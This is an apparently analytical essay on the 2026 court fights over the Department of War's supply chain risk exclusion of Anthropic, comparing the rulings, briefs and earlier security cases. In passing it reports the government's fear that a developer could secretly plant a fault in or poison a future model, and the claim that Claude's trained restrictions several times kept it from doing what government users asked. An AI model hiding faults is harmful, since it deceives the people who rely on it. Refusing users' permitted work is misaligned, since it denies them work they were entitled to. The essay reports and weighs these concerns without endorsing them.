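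Lawyers inside the government may not provide the same check as courts. *Anthropic v. U.S. Department of War* (Parloff, 2026) describes a July 30 hearing in California where the judge asked whether ending a contract solely to stop criticism of the president would violate the First Amendment. The government's lawyer would not say yes or no. Lawyers often avoid hypothetical questions that could hurt them in a later case, so the refusal reveals little about the government's plans, but it would hardly reassure a supplier.

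### The outside briefs

A supplier that fears punishment may also stop telling the public what it knows. In the California case, 38 employees of major AI companies argued that the measures would discourage debate among the people who best understand AI's potential for "catastrophic misuse". Employees of OpenAI and Google also filed a brief supporting Anthropic in the D.C. Circuit.

The employees were making a prediction, and the evidence since then is mixed. OpenAI negotiated and announced firmer limits on surveillance three days after Hegseth ordered the exclusion. Staff of Anthropic's competitors criticized the government in a public filing, although those who signed in the D.C. Circuit did so in their personal capacities.

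Two civil liberties groups, the American Civil Liberties Union and the Center for Democracy and Technology, explained why such warnings matter. According to their *Unopposed Motion of the American Civil Liberties Union* (2026) and the attached brief, federal agencies buy vast quantities of sensitive data about Americans, and no statute stops them from buying data that they would otherwise need a warrant or court order to obtain. The groups expected AI to make this surveillance more intrusive by letting agencies track people's movements and profile them on a large scale.

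Their claims about buying data concern existing practice and law, and they cited documents and news reports as support. The claim about AI is partly a forecast. If the claim is right, Anthropic's refusal drew attention to a gap in the law that Congress might want to close, even if the Pentagon was entitled to buy AI elsewhere.

Other briefs carried weight largely because of who signed them. The signers included the former security officials and service secretaries, whom retired senior officers joined in March. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse also lists 149 former judges, who filed with the Democracy Defenders Fund. Alan Rozenshtein, the law professor who had argued in March that courts could review the exclusion, filed his own brief.

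These signatories make it hard to dismiss court review as an idea for people who know nothing about defense. But former judges can be expected to think well of courts, and a former secretary's signature is not evidence of how suppliers will behave. In its April 8 *Order* (2026), the U.S. Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit accepted the briefs but refused to suspend the exclusion.

### Will capable companies stop selling?

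For more than thirty years, Congress has told agencies to buy ordinary commercial products where they can, normally on commercial terms. TechNet and the three other trade associations argued that this system works only if a supplier can disagree about terms without being treated as a security risk. If officials can exclude a supplier over a contract dispute and skip the required steps, they wrote, technology companies "will rationally recalculate" whether government business is worth the risk.

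Suppose a developer makes $5 million a year in profit from defense work, and an exclusion would cost it $200 million in profit from other customers. The defense work is worth having only if the chance of exclusion is below 2.5 percent a year. The developer can judge that chance fairly well if officials exclude only suppliers they have evidence against, but hardly at all if a secretary may exclude a supplier out of anger. A hearing and a court that overturns baseless exclusions would make the risk smaller and easier to predict.

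A developer that refuses to sell to the government can still be excluded if its model reaches officials through a contractor. Some developers might conclude that it is safest to sell to the government and never argue with it.

There is good evidence that customers became wary of Anthropic. One partner moved its work for the Food and Drug Administration to another model. The National Nuclear Security Administration, which maintains US nuclear weapons, sent Anthropic stop-work orders and told its own teams to pause work that used the company's AI. Several law firms suggested to clients that defense contractors might do best to reconsider working with Anthropic. After the September ruling, lawyers at Blank Rome advised contractors to assess whether to stop using Anthropic's products altogether, according to Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors*.

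Anthropic estimated that if all the measures took effect, it would lose between 50 and 100 percent of its revenue from defense contractors and other clients connected with the department. The wide range suggests that nobody knew much about the likely losses. The company also made the estimate for its own lawsuit, although the government did not rebut it.

The trade associations reported that their members were already having trouble replacing Claude. Some would need at least six months, and many had found no workable substitute for certain tasks. The department gave contractors 180 days to confirm in writing that they had complied, but according to the associations, officials were demanding action within days or weeks.

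The associations named no companies or contracts, so outsiders cannot check these reports. And contractors would face much the same costs if officials excluded a developer for good reasons after a careful hearing. Review would save them money only when it prevented a mistaken exclusion or gave them more time.

None of this is evidence that companies are leaving defense work. The companies that changed course moved away from Anthropic and stayed with the government. OpenAI signed up for classified work on the day Hegseth ordered the exclusion, and even Anthropic kept courting the government with briefings on Mythos and discounts in October.

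Anthropic also kept growing, and the government cited April and June reports of its rising revenue, along with its higher valuation, to argue that the company had suffered little. The District Court gave this little weight because its order had suspended the measures on March 26. That is a fair answer for the president's ban and Hegseth's order to contractors. But Anthropic grew even though the Section 4713 exclusion stayed in force, so losing defense work alone apparently did not do it serious harm.

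The associations' prediction is reasonable, but so far there is little evidence for it. It may still come true slowly. Nobody keeps a list of start-ups that decided not to bid, and a developer could keep its contracts while holding back its newest model. Researchers could test the prediction by counting the bidders for AI contracts over several years.

Litigation helped contractors more immediately by forcing the government to explain what it had banned. The government's lawyers said in court that the Section 3252 exclusion did not cover contractors' work for other customers, including other federal agencies, or work in which Anthropic was not a formal subcontractor, according to *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*.

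This cleared up only part of the confusion. The lawyers would not agree to an order blocking Hegseth's wider ban on commercial activity with Anthropic and said the department would "take action as needed". In late April, the associations' members were still asking whether that ban was coming.

### Rules made before the emergency

The legal scholar Stephen Holmes (2009) questioned the assumption behind most arguments about speed, that rules get in the way when time is short. His *In Case of Emergency* describes two nurses hurrying to give blood to his daughter, who was in a coma after a fall. One nurse read the blood type from the bag and the other read it from her chart, and then they swapped and did it again. They knew delay could be dangerous, but they took the time to check because a mistake could have been fatal.

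Holmes argued that urgency is itself a reason to have rules. People under pressure may freeze, or focus on one threat and miss another, and they are slow to admit mistakes. A practiced routine spares them from working out what to do and helps them act together. He was responding to officials and scholars of the Bush years who thought the president had to be free of legal constraints to fight terrorism. Holmes thought a constraint could make a government more effective as well as restrain it. A review in Jotwell observed that people often value law only as a restraint, which the medieval jurist Bracton called "the bridle of power".

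Holmes anticipated the main objection, which is that emergency room staff can learn which rules work because they treat the same injuries again and again, whereas a national emergency may be unlike any before it. *Deference to the Executive in the United States After September 11* (Eric Posner, 2013) defended deference against Holmes and summarized his argument as a claim that rules are better than standards in a crisis. A rule specifies the step in advance, such as reading the label twice, while a standard, such as "take reasonable care", leaves more to judgment.

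The objection is persuasive about how to respond to the threat itself, since nobody in 2010 could have written a good rule for handling a language model that might hide a fault. But Holmes pointed out that people make familiar mistakes even when the threat is new. Whether the danger is a counterfeit chip or a poisoned model, rules can address those mistakes by requiring that a second person check the facts or that officials consider a milder measure.

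Bad rules can also make an emergency worse. Holmes cited a five-step checklist for intensive care units in Michigan, with instructions such as washing hands and wearing sterile gowns. Within three months, bloodstream infections fell by two thirds. Then a research-protection office banned the checklist because patients and staff had not given informed consent. A law that required a 30-day hearing while a faulty model was still giving orders would be similarly harmful.

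The Department of War already required an intelligence official to assess the risk, which provided something like a check by a second person. Michael instead assessed the company he was negotiating with, so that check was missing.

Holmes's hospital story supports prepared procedures more directly than it supports courts, because hospitals enforce their routines through training and supervision rather than through judges. The case for courts depends on what happens when officials ignore the procedure. Holmes wanted rules that the executive could not "selectively apply, revise, or flout at will". Congress could in principle enforce such rules too, but when Hegseth's notices omitted the required discussion of milder measures, the committees apparently did not ask for it.

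### Slow courts, secret facts and cautious officials

Courts are slow. Anthropic waited more than five months for one ruling and more than six for the other. But a lawsuit delays an exclusion only if a judge suspends the exclusion while the case is pending. The D.C. Circuit refused to suspend it, so the wait there hurt Anthropic more than the government.

The California court suspended the measures it was reviewing, and noted in August that the government had shown no harm from more than five months without them. But the department still had its Section 4713 exclusion for almost all of that time, so that period does not show what would happen if judges left it with no exclusion at all.

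Secret evidence is a harder problem. In past cases about groups that the government had labelled security threats, the D.C. Circuit required officials to disclose the unclassified material and accept a written reply before acting, unless they could show a specific need for urgency, but let them keep classified material secret. A supplier under the same rules may therefore answer the wrong accusation. Suppose an informant has said that one of its engineers takes orders from a foreign government. The company doesn't know this and sends the Pentagon a reply about its software tests. A judge can read the informant's report in private, but both the judge and the officials might be unaware that the engineer left the company a year ago.

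Even then, the judge can check that the report exists, that officials had it before they decided, and that it concerns the right company. These checks would catch an exclusion made without evidence, though not every error.

Fear of losing in court may also make officials hesitate over justified exclusions. Legal pressure mostly discourages exclusion, because a supplier can sue over one, while soldiers who might suffer from a dangerous product would struggle to make the department exclude anyone. Hesitation would do the most damage when the evidence is incomplete and the possible harm is great. Political pressure can work the other way, since an official who left a tampered model in place would have to explain it to Congress. It is difficult to know how often officials hesitate, though Hegseth does not seem to have done so.

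Judges can reduce this fear through the remedy they choose. In Hesai's case, and in earlier ones about alleged terrorist groups, the D.C. Circuit found that officials had not followed a fair procedure but left the labels in place while the officials fixed the procedure. An official who expects that result has little reason to hold back in a real emergency. But a supplier that wins benefits less, because its customers can keep leaving while the government repeats the procedure.

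## Why did one court strike down the exclusion and another uphold it?

On August 27, 2026, Judge Rita Lin struck down the Section 3252 exclusion of Anthropic and ruled that agencies could not carry out the president's ban. Four weeks later, the D.C. Circuit upheld the Section 4713 exclusion by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote the majority opinion, which Judge Neomi Rao joined. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented.

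The courts reached different results partly because they applied different statutes. The majority said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's reading of Section 3252, which defines supply chain risk more narrowly than the other statute. But the courts also described the same events differently and disagreed about what the government must do before it excludes a company, and neither disagreement came from the difference in statutory wording.

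### Why there were two cases

Anthropic had to split its complaint between two courts because only the D.C. Circuit may review a Section 4713 exclusion. The president's ban and Hegseth's order to military contractors did not rely on FASCSA, so Anthropic challenged them in a district court, along with the Section 3252 exclusion.

Two days after the May hearing in the Washington case, the judges asked both sides for more briefs, due June 4. That day, Anthropic told the court that the department had ruled on the company's request for reconsideration. Anthropic then filed a second petition, apparently against that ruling, and the court joined it to the first on June 24, according to the docket kept by the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse. By September, the judges were reviewing an exclusion that the department had kept in place after hearing from the company, and this reconsideration helped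 the government on the question of notice.

Lin ruled first, and the government quickly told the appeals court that her decision did not help Anthropic because the two exclusions were "distinct agency actions", according to MLex's *US government says Anthropic's court win doesn't overturn risk designation* (2026). The exclusions did rest on different statutes. The constitutional claims overlapped much more, but neither court had to follow the other on those either. Lin is bound by the Ninth Circuit and the Supreme Court, and the D.C. Circuit is not bound by a district judge in California.

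Lin could also look beyond the administrative record for the constitutional claims. She used Anthropic's account of the February 24 meeting, which the government did not dispute. She admitted Michael's friendly email of March 4 as evidence of bad faith, but said she would have reached the same result without it. The additional evidence does not seem to explain much of the difference between the rulings, because the appeals judges also had some of Anthropic's evidence and quoted its chief science officer on how the company trains Claude.

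### Does a supply chain risk need a bad motive?

Michael had argued that Anthropic's contract terms met the definition in Section 3252 because they gave the company a veto over operations. Lin disagreed. The definition covers what an "adversary" may do through sabotage, malicious functions or other subversion, and she read it as aimed at covert acts and hacks, not at a supplier's open refusal of a contract term. She wrote that a company does not become a potential adversary by asking probing questions or stubbornly insisting on a term, even if the department trusts it less afterwards.

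She also worried that the government's reading, under which distrust was enough, would let a secretary exclude any supplier he found arrogant and avoid the protections that companies have in debarment. She was willing to give the department the greatest possible deference, but she still wanted some basis for suspecting a covert act and found none.

FASCSA instead covers "any person", and its list of harmful acts begins with "sabotage" and ends with "otherwise manipulate". "Manipulate" can mean simply to control something, or to control it by unfair or deceptive means. The majority chose roughly the first meaning. *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc* notes that the majority relied on a dictionary for key parts of its ruling (Frazier, 2026).

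On that reading, a developer that trains its model to refuse certain tasks is manipulating the model's design to affect its use, whatever the developer's motives. Anthropic admits that it trains restrictions into Claude, so the majority could find a supply chain risk without finding that anyone at Anthropic meant harm.

The text gives this reading some support. Congress put "maliciously" in front of only one item on the list, the introduction of an unwanted function, so it knew how to require malice and did not clearly require it for the other items. "Extract data" can also describe conduct that isn't hostile. A company might copy the Army's repair records only to improve its product, and the Army would still have good reason to exclude that company.

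But lawyers usually read the last item in a list as similar to the items before it, and the earlier items here include "sabotage," which is a strong word. Every software developer deliberately changes the design of its product to affect how the product works. If "manipulate" covers all such changes, Congress had little reason to mention sabotage or malicious functions.

Henderson objected that on the majority's reading, openly enforcing a contract would count as manipulation. Suppose the contract for the truck-repair program lets the Army process 10,000 records a day, and the developer's server rejects the next one. The developer has controlled the program's operation so as to deny its use. The Army agreed to the limit and can read it in the contract, yet the limit would fit the definition as well as a hidden fault would. It is hard to believe that Congress meant to put the two together.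 (The Clearinghouse's summary has Henderson arguing that Anthropic "did" fall within the definition, which reverses her position.)

The majority's reading is easier to defend if the definition is only the first test. An agency head must also find that the exclusion is necessary to protect national security and that no milder measure is reasonably available. A cap on truck records would fail both requirements. So a broad definition might do little harm as long as courts examine those findings closely.

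Because the statute covers "any person", an American company can be the source of a supply chain risk without being an adversary. But the phrase does not specify what that person has to do. It would still have a purpose if the statute covered only sabotage, since an American engineer could plant a fault.

Frazier argues that Congress's own words point to a different kind of threat from the one the majority accepted, though he concedes that legislative history alone does not decide a case. Legislators often write a law with one kind of offender in mind but choose words that also cover others. Still, the history is a reason to hesitate before reading the law to cover a supplier that states its restrictions openly.

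The majority's definition also does not match the dispute. Anthropic's two limits existed only in the contract, and refusing to delete a contract term does not change a model's design. To bring Anthropic within the definition, the majority needed to connect the contract dispute to something the company had built into Claude or might build into it later.

### The fear about future versions

By the summer, the government feared that Anthropic would put a fault into a later version of Claude. It no longer argued that the company could interfere with a copy already running on military systems.

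Lin did not think this justified the exclusion, because the government had offered no evidence that the department's own tests would miss a planted fault. She noted that many of the department's software suppliers could try to slip something harmful into an update. The only difference was that Anthropic had asked questions and publicly explained its refusal, and she saw no reason to infer from this that it would secretly sabotage its models.

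The majority started from Anthropic's own descriptions of its product. It quoted Amodei's statement that training gives Claude an "identity, character, values, and personality". The restrictions Anthropic trains into Claude had, "on more than one occasion", stopped it from doing what government users asked. A later dispute over whether the contract allowed Claude to be used in a military operation abroad had left the department unsure whether the model would work "as needed and intended".

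On this view, a fixed copy of Claude solves the problem only for a while, because its replacement will contain whatever restrictions Anthropic has chosen by then.

But the majority cited open refusals, which testers would probably catch before the department installed a new version. Those refusals were also accidental, so they are poor evidence that Anthropic would plant a hidden fault.

The refusals also do little to distinguish Anthropic from its competitors, which train their models to refuse some requests too. The government could treat suppliers differently, but it needed a reason to exclude Anthropic, so its case depended heavily on the dispute over the military operation.

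The two courts almost seem to describe different incidents. Lin described one unexplained comment to a software vendor, after which Amodei assured the department that Anthropic had no objection. The majority described a contract dispute that left the department uncertain.

Both descriptions could be accurate, since one question can start a dispute. A judge reviewing the department's decision under FASCSA asks whether a reasonable official could have reached it on the record, even if the judge would have decided differently. A reasonable official who heard about such a comment could expect trouble over the next operation. But after Amodei's assurance, the official would need some further reason to expect the company to alter its model rather than argue again.

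Thayer, who had supported the government in the Washington case, agreed with Lin that invoking "national security" must not end judicial review. But he thought she gave too little weight to what the department must be able to demand from a supplier it depends on. That concern is a good reason to buy from another company, but it doesn't make Anthropic an adversary under Section 3252. The same concern was sufficient under FASCSA because the majority used a broader definition.

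### Did anyone consider milder measures?

Both statutes require a written finding that "less intrusive measures are not reasonably available", so their wording cannot explain why the courts reached different results on this question.

Hegseth made that finding in a stock sentence, and Michael later declared, without elaborating, that the department had considered milder measures. Lin concluded that Hegseth had only recited the requirement. One alternative she mentioned was for the department to use its ordinary purchasing powers to remove Claude from its national security systems, with Anthropic's help.

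The government replied that any such error was harmless, partly because Congress had not asked for more information. Lin answered that this did not show what Congress would have done if Hegseth had given it the information the statute required. She would excuse a procedural error only if it clearly had no effect on the decision or on how officials reached it.

The majority upheld the exclusion despite the same thin explanation. Its remark that the department could not rely on systems "trapped in amber" suggests why it would reject one alternative, keeping the installed version of Claude and refusing new ones. The remark does not address other alternatives, such as asking for outside checks on Anthropic's training or removing Claude only from weapons and command systems. These might have failed, but Michael did not discuss them in his memorandum.

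The best defense of the majority's result is that the department had already tried something milder by negotiating with Anthropic for months. When those talks failed, Hegseth might reasonably have thought that he did not need a written analysis.

This defense works if the danger was that Anthropic would enforce its contract, but not if the danger was secret tampering, because a company willing to secretly tamper with its model would also sign a clause. If the department had briefly discussed alternatives in writing, it would have had to say which danger it meant. That requirement would also have limited the effect of the majority's broad definition of "manipulate." If the word covers ordinary product design and a court accepts a stock sentence on alternatives, a secretary can exclude almost any software supplier whose terms he dislikes.

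### Notice and urgency

When the government damages a company's reputation, the Constitution normally requires a hearing only if the government has also taken away something to which the company had a legal right. Lin cited a 1971 Supreme Court case about a law that let officials post the names of "excessive" drinkers and barred others from selling them alcohol. The posting both disgraced people and took away their right to buy alcohol. Lin found that Anthropic had suffered both kinds of harm, because Hegseth had labelled it a danger to the country and it had lost the right to compete for federal work.

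Anthropic was therefore entitled to an explanation and a chance to answer before the exclusion, unless there was an emergency. Lin found no emergency, because the department controlled when it would install future models and so had time to hear from the company. She accepted that many exclusions under Section 3252 would need no prior notice, because the supplier would be a foreign company without the same constitutional rights or the danger would be immediate.

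The majority held that the department had treated Anthropic fairly, even though the hearing came after the exclusion. The department had "promptly notified the company of the exclusion and its supporting rationale" and then given it a fair opportunity to object.

The statutes explain some of this disagreement. FASCSA lets an agency head "temporarily delay" notice if he "determines" that an urgent national security interest requires immediate action. A judge applying those words asks whether the secretary's determination was reasonable, which is easier for the government to show than that an emergency existed. *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (Morse, 2026) describes the ruling as approving an immediate exclusion on urgent grounds. Section 3252 contains no urgency clause, so Lin had only the constitutional standard to apply.

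But Congress cannot waive a company's constitutional rights by statute, so the appeals judges had to apply that standard too. A month earlier, in Hesai, their court had required a specific need for urgency. That need is hard to identify here because the department planned to keep using Claude for up to six months, even though the country was at war and a commander might reasonably want to stop relying on a doubtful supplier.

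Hegseth also gave up any advantage of surprise when he announced the exclusion on social media. He could have sent Anthropic a letter that same day giving the reasons. If Anthropic had wanted to sabotage a future model, it would have learned little from the letter beyond what he had already announced.

It is also debatable whether the department gave its reasons promptly. By Anthropic's account, the determination arrived fifteen days after the notice, which is not long for a government agency but is a fairly long wait for a company whose customers are already asking whether they should leave.

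The courts also differed over whether a hearing after the exclusion could make up for the lack of one beforehand. Lin refused to assume that an earlier hearing would have made no difference. The majority could point out that the department had since considered Anthropic's objections and kept the exclusion.

This is some evidence that an earlier reply would have failed as well. But letting a later hearing cure a missing one is a poor general rule, because an agency that can hold the hearing afterward and confirm its decision has little reason to hold it first, even when there is plenty of time. Prior notice also lets a supplier answer before its customers have to react, which is useful even when it won't change the official's mind.

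Lin found that the department had broken a regulation requiring an intelligence assessment. That part of her ruling on procedure could not apply to the other case, because the regulation covers Section 3252 and not FASCSA.

### Did Anthropic lose its place for speaking or for refusing?

Both courts considered whether the government had punished Anthropic for protected speech, and they reached opposite conclusions from much of the same evidence.

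The government first argued to Lin that the dispute involved only a negotiation, not speech. She rejected this. The Supreme Court has recognized that even bargaining over public employees' pay can raise matters of great public concern, and she thought the proper limits on military AI clearly did. Once Anthropic had shown that its statements were a substantial motive for the measures, the government had to prove that it would have taken the same measures without those statements, not just that it could have.

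Lin thought the government had failed. She relied on the hostile announcements of February 27 and on Michael's complaints about the press. She thought announcing the punishment before the formal process began made sense only as an attempt to make a public example of the company.

The government argued that Hegseth was entitled to favor an outcome before the paperwork was done. It cited a 2022 Supreme Court case in which an agency announced its preference and later reached the same decision. Lin replied that the agency in that case had taken six weeks to reconsider. Michael's memorandum was ready one business day after Hegseth's order.

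The D.C. Circuit's majority found that the department had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term that the department considered essential, not for supporting more regulation of AI.

The order of events supports this, because Hegseth made his threat two days before Amodei published the refusal. If Anthropic had refused in a private letter, Hegseth would have had the same reason to act.

Some of Lin's evidence on this point is weaker than she suggests. She emphasized that the department had accepted Anthropic's restrictions for two years and expressed distrust only after the disagreement became public. But the department did not ask Anthropic to drop the restrictions until autumn 2025, so it had no refusal to react to before then. Lin also treated the government's later claim that it feared tampering "regardless of" the contract as a concession that Anthropic could not have saved itself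 by accepting the terms. But a lawyer's account, months later, of the department's fears is weak evidence of what Hegseth would have done on February 27, when his own ultimatum implied that Anthropic could still save itself by accepting.

The majority's explanation has a different weakness. It contrasts refusing a contract term with supporting AI regulation, but Anthropic's public criticism of the department's demand falls between the two, and Michael complained about that criticism in his memorandum. The department may have wanted to exclude Anthropic for criticizing the demand publicly as well as for refusing it. If so, it matters how the department would have treated a company that refused quietly, but nobody knows, because no other developer is known to have done so under the same policy.

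The difference in what each court reviewed can explain part of the disagreement. Lin considered the president's ban, Hegseth's order to contractors and the Section 3252 exclusion together, and the government's lawyer agreed at the hearing that she should. The ban covered agencies with no role in national security, and no statute authorized the order to contractors. Measures that go so far beyond the stated danger are strong evidence of a wish to punish. The D.C. Circuit reviewed only an exclusion from the department's own supply chain, which looks much more like a dissatisfied customer's decision.

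One could therefore consistently think that the president's ban was retaliation and the Section 4713 exclusion was not. The two exclusions are much harder to distinguish in this way, because Hegseth made both determinations on March 3 and relied on Michael's memorandum for both. If the memorandum's complaints about the press show an unlawful motive for one exclusion, they are evidence of the same motive for the other.

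### What remains in force

The rulings leave the four measures in different positions.

| Measure | What the court decided | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| The president's order that all agencies stop using Claude | Lin found unlawful retaliation and a denial of due process | The agencies that took part may not carry it out |
| Hegseth's order that military contractors end all business with Anthropic | Lin found that no statute authorized it, as the government conceded | Struck down |
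| The Section 3252 exclusion | Lin found that it violated the statute and the Constitution | Struck down |
| The Section 4713 exclusion | The D.C. Circuit upheld it | In force for Department of War systems and contracts |

The government had asked Lin to send the Section 3252 exclusion back to the department for correction without cancelling it, as the D.C. Circuit did in Hesai's case. Lin refused because she had found that Anthropic did not meet the definition, a problem that better paperwork could not fix. She also refused to delay her injunction by seven days.

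In California, Anthropic argued that the president had no power to order agencies to stop using its products, but Lin found that it had not proved this. She blocked the ban because of its motive and the lack of a hearing. A president might therefore be able to give a similar order about another supplier for a legitimate reason. Individual agencies can also still lawfully end their contracts with Anthropic.

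Lin's ruling changes little in practice for defense work while the Section 4713 exclusion stands, because Section 4713 covers more products than Section 3252. A contractor cannot use Claude in the Army's truck-repair program under a contract that applies the exclusion. The contractor can still use Claude to serve the Food and Drug Administration and do business with Anthropic outside its government work.

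Anthropic asked the D.C. Circuit on October 13 to rehear the case, before either the same three judges or the full court. It argues that the majority's rule gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors even without evidence of hostility or bad motive, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). Anthropic also argues that Hegseth skipped the notice that Congress required, and that the decision conflicts with earlier Supreme Court and D.C. Circuit cases and with Lin's ruling. The alleged conflict with Lin's ruling is the least persuasive of these arguments on the definition of supply chain risk, because she was interpreting different words, but it is more persuasive on notice and retaliation.

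On November 20, when the full court had not yet decided whether to rehear the case, Morse predicted that it probably would. He based this on three major cases since 2018 in which the D.C. Circuit had reversed rulings by its own panels in favor of the executive. Those cases show that the full court is willing to step in, but three examples are not much to base a forecast on, and appeals courts turn down most requests for a full-court rehearing.

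Even if the court agrees to rehear the case, Anthropic will not automatically regain its defense work. The court would normally cancel the panel's judgment, but the exclusion comes from Hegseth's determination, so it would continue unless the judges suspended it or eventually struck it down.

The Ninth Circuit has not ruled on the dispute. The government appealed Lin's March injunction on April 2, and both sides then agreed to pause the appeal until the D.C. Circuit decided its case. A final judgment normally replaces a preliminary injunction, so the paused appeal may have little left to resolve. To challenge Lin's August decision, the government would have to appeal her final judgment within 60 days. If the Ninth Circuit agreed with her on retaliation or prior notice while the D.C. Circuit's ruling stood, the Supreme Court would have a stronger reason to take up those questions.

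## Have courts delayed national-security exclusions in practice?

No court suspended the Section 4713 exclusion of Anthropic. It took effect when the company learned of it on March 4, 2026, and was still in force when the D.C. Circuit upheld it in September. Most foreign companies that have challenged US security measures also remained subject to them during the months judges took to rule. In a few cases, a judge stopped the government within weeks, and the claim that court review hinders security depends mainly on those cases.

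### The record since 2012

The table below compares nine other disputes with the two over Anthropic. Only some of them concern what the government buys. Ralls, a Chinese-owned company, had bought wind farm projects, and Congress wanted TikTok's Chinese owner to sell the app. Xiaomi, Luokung, Hesai, DJI and WuXi AppTec were on Pentagon lists of companies with alleged ties to China's military. In 2021 a listing barred Americans from investing in the company, but today it mainly bars certain agencies from buying from it.

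Each count of days runs from the measure the court reviewed to its first ruling on that measure. Hesai and DJI were already on the Pentagon's list before the dates shown.

| Case | Government's action | Days to first ruling | Suspended? | Result | What the government did next |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ralls | September 28, 2012: president orders sale of wind farm projects | About 150 | No | 2014: appeals court finds the procedure unfair | Settled with Ralls in 2015 |
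| Kaspersky | September 13, 2017: civilian agencies must remove its software | 259 | No | 2018: government wins | Banned US sales of the software in 2024 |
| Huawei | August 13, 2018: Congress bans its equipment from federal contracts | 554 | No | 2020: government wins | Extended the ban to contractors' own use, as the law required |
| Xiaomi | January 14, 2021: Pentagon listing | 57 | Yes | Preliminary ruling for Xiaomi | Agreed to drop the listing in May 2021 |
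| Luokung | January 14, 2021: Pentagon listing | 111 | Yes | Preliminary ruling for Luokung | Left it off the new list in June 2021 |
| TikTok | April 24, 2024: Congress orders a sale or a ban | 226 | No | January 2025: Supreme Court upholds the law | President postponed enforcement for about a year |
| Hesai | October 15, 2024: Pentagon relisting | 269 | No | August 2026: appeals court finds the procedure unfair but leaves the listing in place | Had already listed it again in June 2026 |
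| DJI | January 7, 2025: Pentagon relisting | 262 | No | August 2026: appeals court sends one finding back | Had already listed it again in June 2026 |
| WuXi AppTec | June 8, 2026: Pentagon listing | 60 | Yes | Preliminary ruling for WuXi | Case continued |
| Anthropic, Section 3252 | February 27, 2026: public announcement | 27 | Yes | August 2026: court strikes it down | Kept the Section 4713 exclusion |
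| Anthropic, Section 4713 | March 3, 2026: written determination | 36 | No | September 2026: court upholds it | Kept it in force |

Courts suspended four of the eleven measures, after 27 to 111 days. They left the other seven in effect during the litigation, and the first ruling on five of those took more than seven months. The companies caused some of that delay. Huawei waited almost seven months to sue. DJI first asked the Pentagon to remove it from the list, then sued two years after it was first listed.

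The government's own timetables were often slower than the courts. When the Department of Homeland Security told agencies to drop Kaspersky's antivirus software, it gave them 90 days before removal had to begin and invited the company to respond in the meantime. Congress gave agencies a year to stop buying Huawei equipment. In December 2023 it barred the Pentagon from contracting with companies on the Chinese military list, but only from June 30, 2026, according to the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia in *Wuxi Apptec Co., Ltd. v. U.S. Department of Defense* (2026). Officials can hear from a company during lead times like these without delaying the exclusion.

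In TikTok's case, the president caused the delay. The Supreme Court upheld the law two days before it was due to take effect, and President Trump then repeatedly postponed enforcement while his administration arranged a sale.

The best example of delay by a court also involves TikTok, though it is not in the table. In August 2020 Trump used an emergency-powers law to order a ban on dealings with the app's owner. On September 27, hours before app stores had to stop offering TikTok, a judge in Washington suspended that part of the ban because the emergency law does not let the president restrict the exchange of information. President Biden withdrew the order in June 2021, and Congress did not pass its own law until 2024. If the app was as dangerous as both administrations said, Americans were exposed to it for several more years. The ruling stopped a measure that officials considered urgent,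 though the judge was responsible for only part of the delay, since Biden could have pressed the government's appeal.

### What the government had left out

Ralls had bought four small companies that planned wind farms in Oregon, in or near airspace the Navy used for training. President Obama ordered it to sell them. Ralls had been able to argue its case to the committee that reviews foreign investments, but the government had not shown it the unclassified evidence. The D.C. Circuit held that Ralls should have seen this evidence and had a chance to rebut it before the president decided. The government could keep its classified evidence secret, and the order to sell stayed in place.

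Ten years after the Ralls ruling, the government was still making this mistake. Hesai makes laser sensors that help cars map their surroundings. The Pentagon listed it in January 2024, and Hesai sued in May. The trade newsletter WTTL, citing the *Financial Times*, reported that government lawyers had concluded they could not win. In October the Pentagon withdrew the listing and immediately issued a new one with additional grounds and evidence. The lawsuit seems to have made the government improve its case without getting Hesai off the list.

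But the Pentagon again gave no notice, and Hesai saw the unclassified evidence only after the decision was final. A district judge ruled in July 2025 that Hesai had not shown that this harmed the company, according to MLex's *Hesai Technology denied judgment against US DOD in APA case* (2025).

On appeal, the government argued that a company with advance warning might hide its ties to China by spinning off assets or concealing its owners. Judge Garcia (2026), in *Hesai Technology Co., Ltd v. United States Department of Defense*, accepted that a specific danger of this sort could justify listing a company before notifying it, but found that the Pentagon had not shown one. Hesai was publicly traded and already knew that it was under suspicion, so a warning letter would have given it little new reason to hide anything. Hesai stayed on the list for the 22 months between its relisting and the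 end of the appeal.

The main problem in Xiaomi's case was the evidence. The Pentagon relied largely on the phone maker's investment in 5G and artificial intelligence, and on an award its founder had received from the Chinese government for building socialism. The judge pointed out that 5G and AI were becoming standard in consumer electronics, and that more than 500 people had received the award, including the head of a baby formula company. He also doubted that the matter was urgent, because Congress had created the power to make such lists in 1998 and the Pentagon had barely used it for two decades. He issued an injunction three days before the ban on investing in Xiaomi was due to start. The government gave up two months later, which suggests that it had no better evidence.

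A similar case in August 2026 involved WuXi AppTec, which develops and manufactures drugs for other companies. The Pentagon gave three grounds for listing it, including a 5.32 percent stake held through a fund tied to a state-owned aircraft maker and a study a subsidiary did with a military hospital. The court found that all three grounds were likely to fail even under "extremely deferential" review.

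WuXi first briefed Pentagon officials about its business in August 2024. The Pentagon made a listing public in February 2026, withdrew it about an hour later, and issued it again in June with the same one-sentence reason. The 60 days before the court's ruling seem short by comparison, but they were long for WuXi because its customers and suppliers had already begun cancelling contracts.

### How far these cases can be trusted

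Courts have seldom stopped a security measure, and when they did, the government's evidence or legal authority was usually weak. But eleven measures are a small sample, and few of them resemble the emergencies that worry defenders of fast executive action. In most of these cases, officials feared what a company might do over several years, so they provide little evidence of how a judge would treat an exclusion issued the day after engineers found a fault in a military model.

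A company that faces strong evidence may also choose not to sue, so the cases that reach a judge probably make the government's decisions look worse than they are on average. Some exclusions may be secret. Nobody can count the exclusions that officials dropped because their lawyers expected to lose, and these may matter more than the delays that courts ordered.

Some results depended on how the lawyers argued. Four days before the Hesai ruling, the same judge rejected a similar complaint from the drone maker DJI, which had also received no notice. Hesai argued that the listing had taken away its right to compete for government contracts. DJI argued only that the listing had largely shut it out of its business, which was hard to believe because it had about 90 percent of the world's consumer drone market. Garcia (2026) explained in *SZ DJI Technology Co., Ltd. v. United States Department of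 Defense* that DJI had forfeited the argument that later worked for Hesai.

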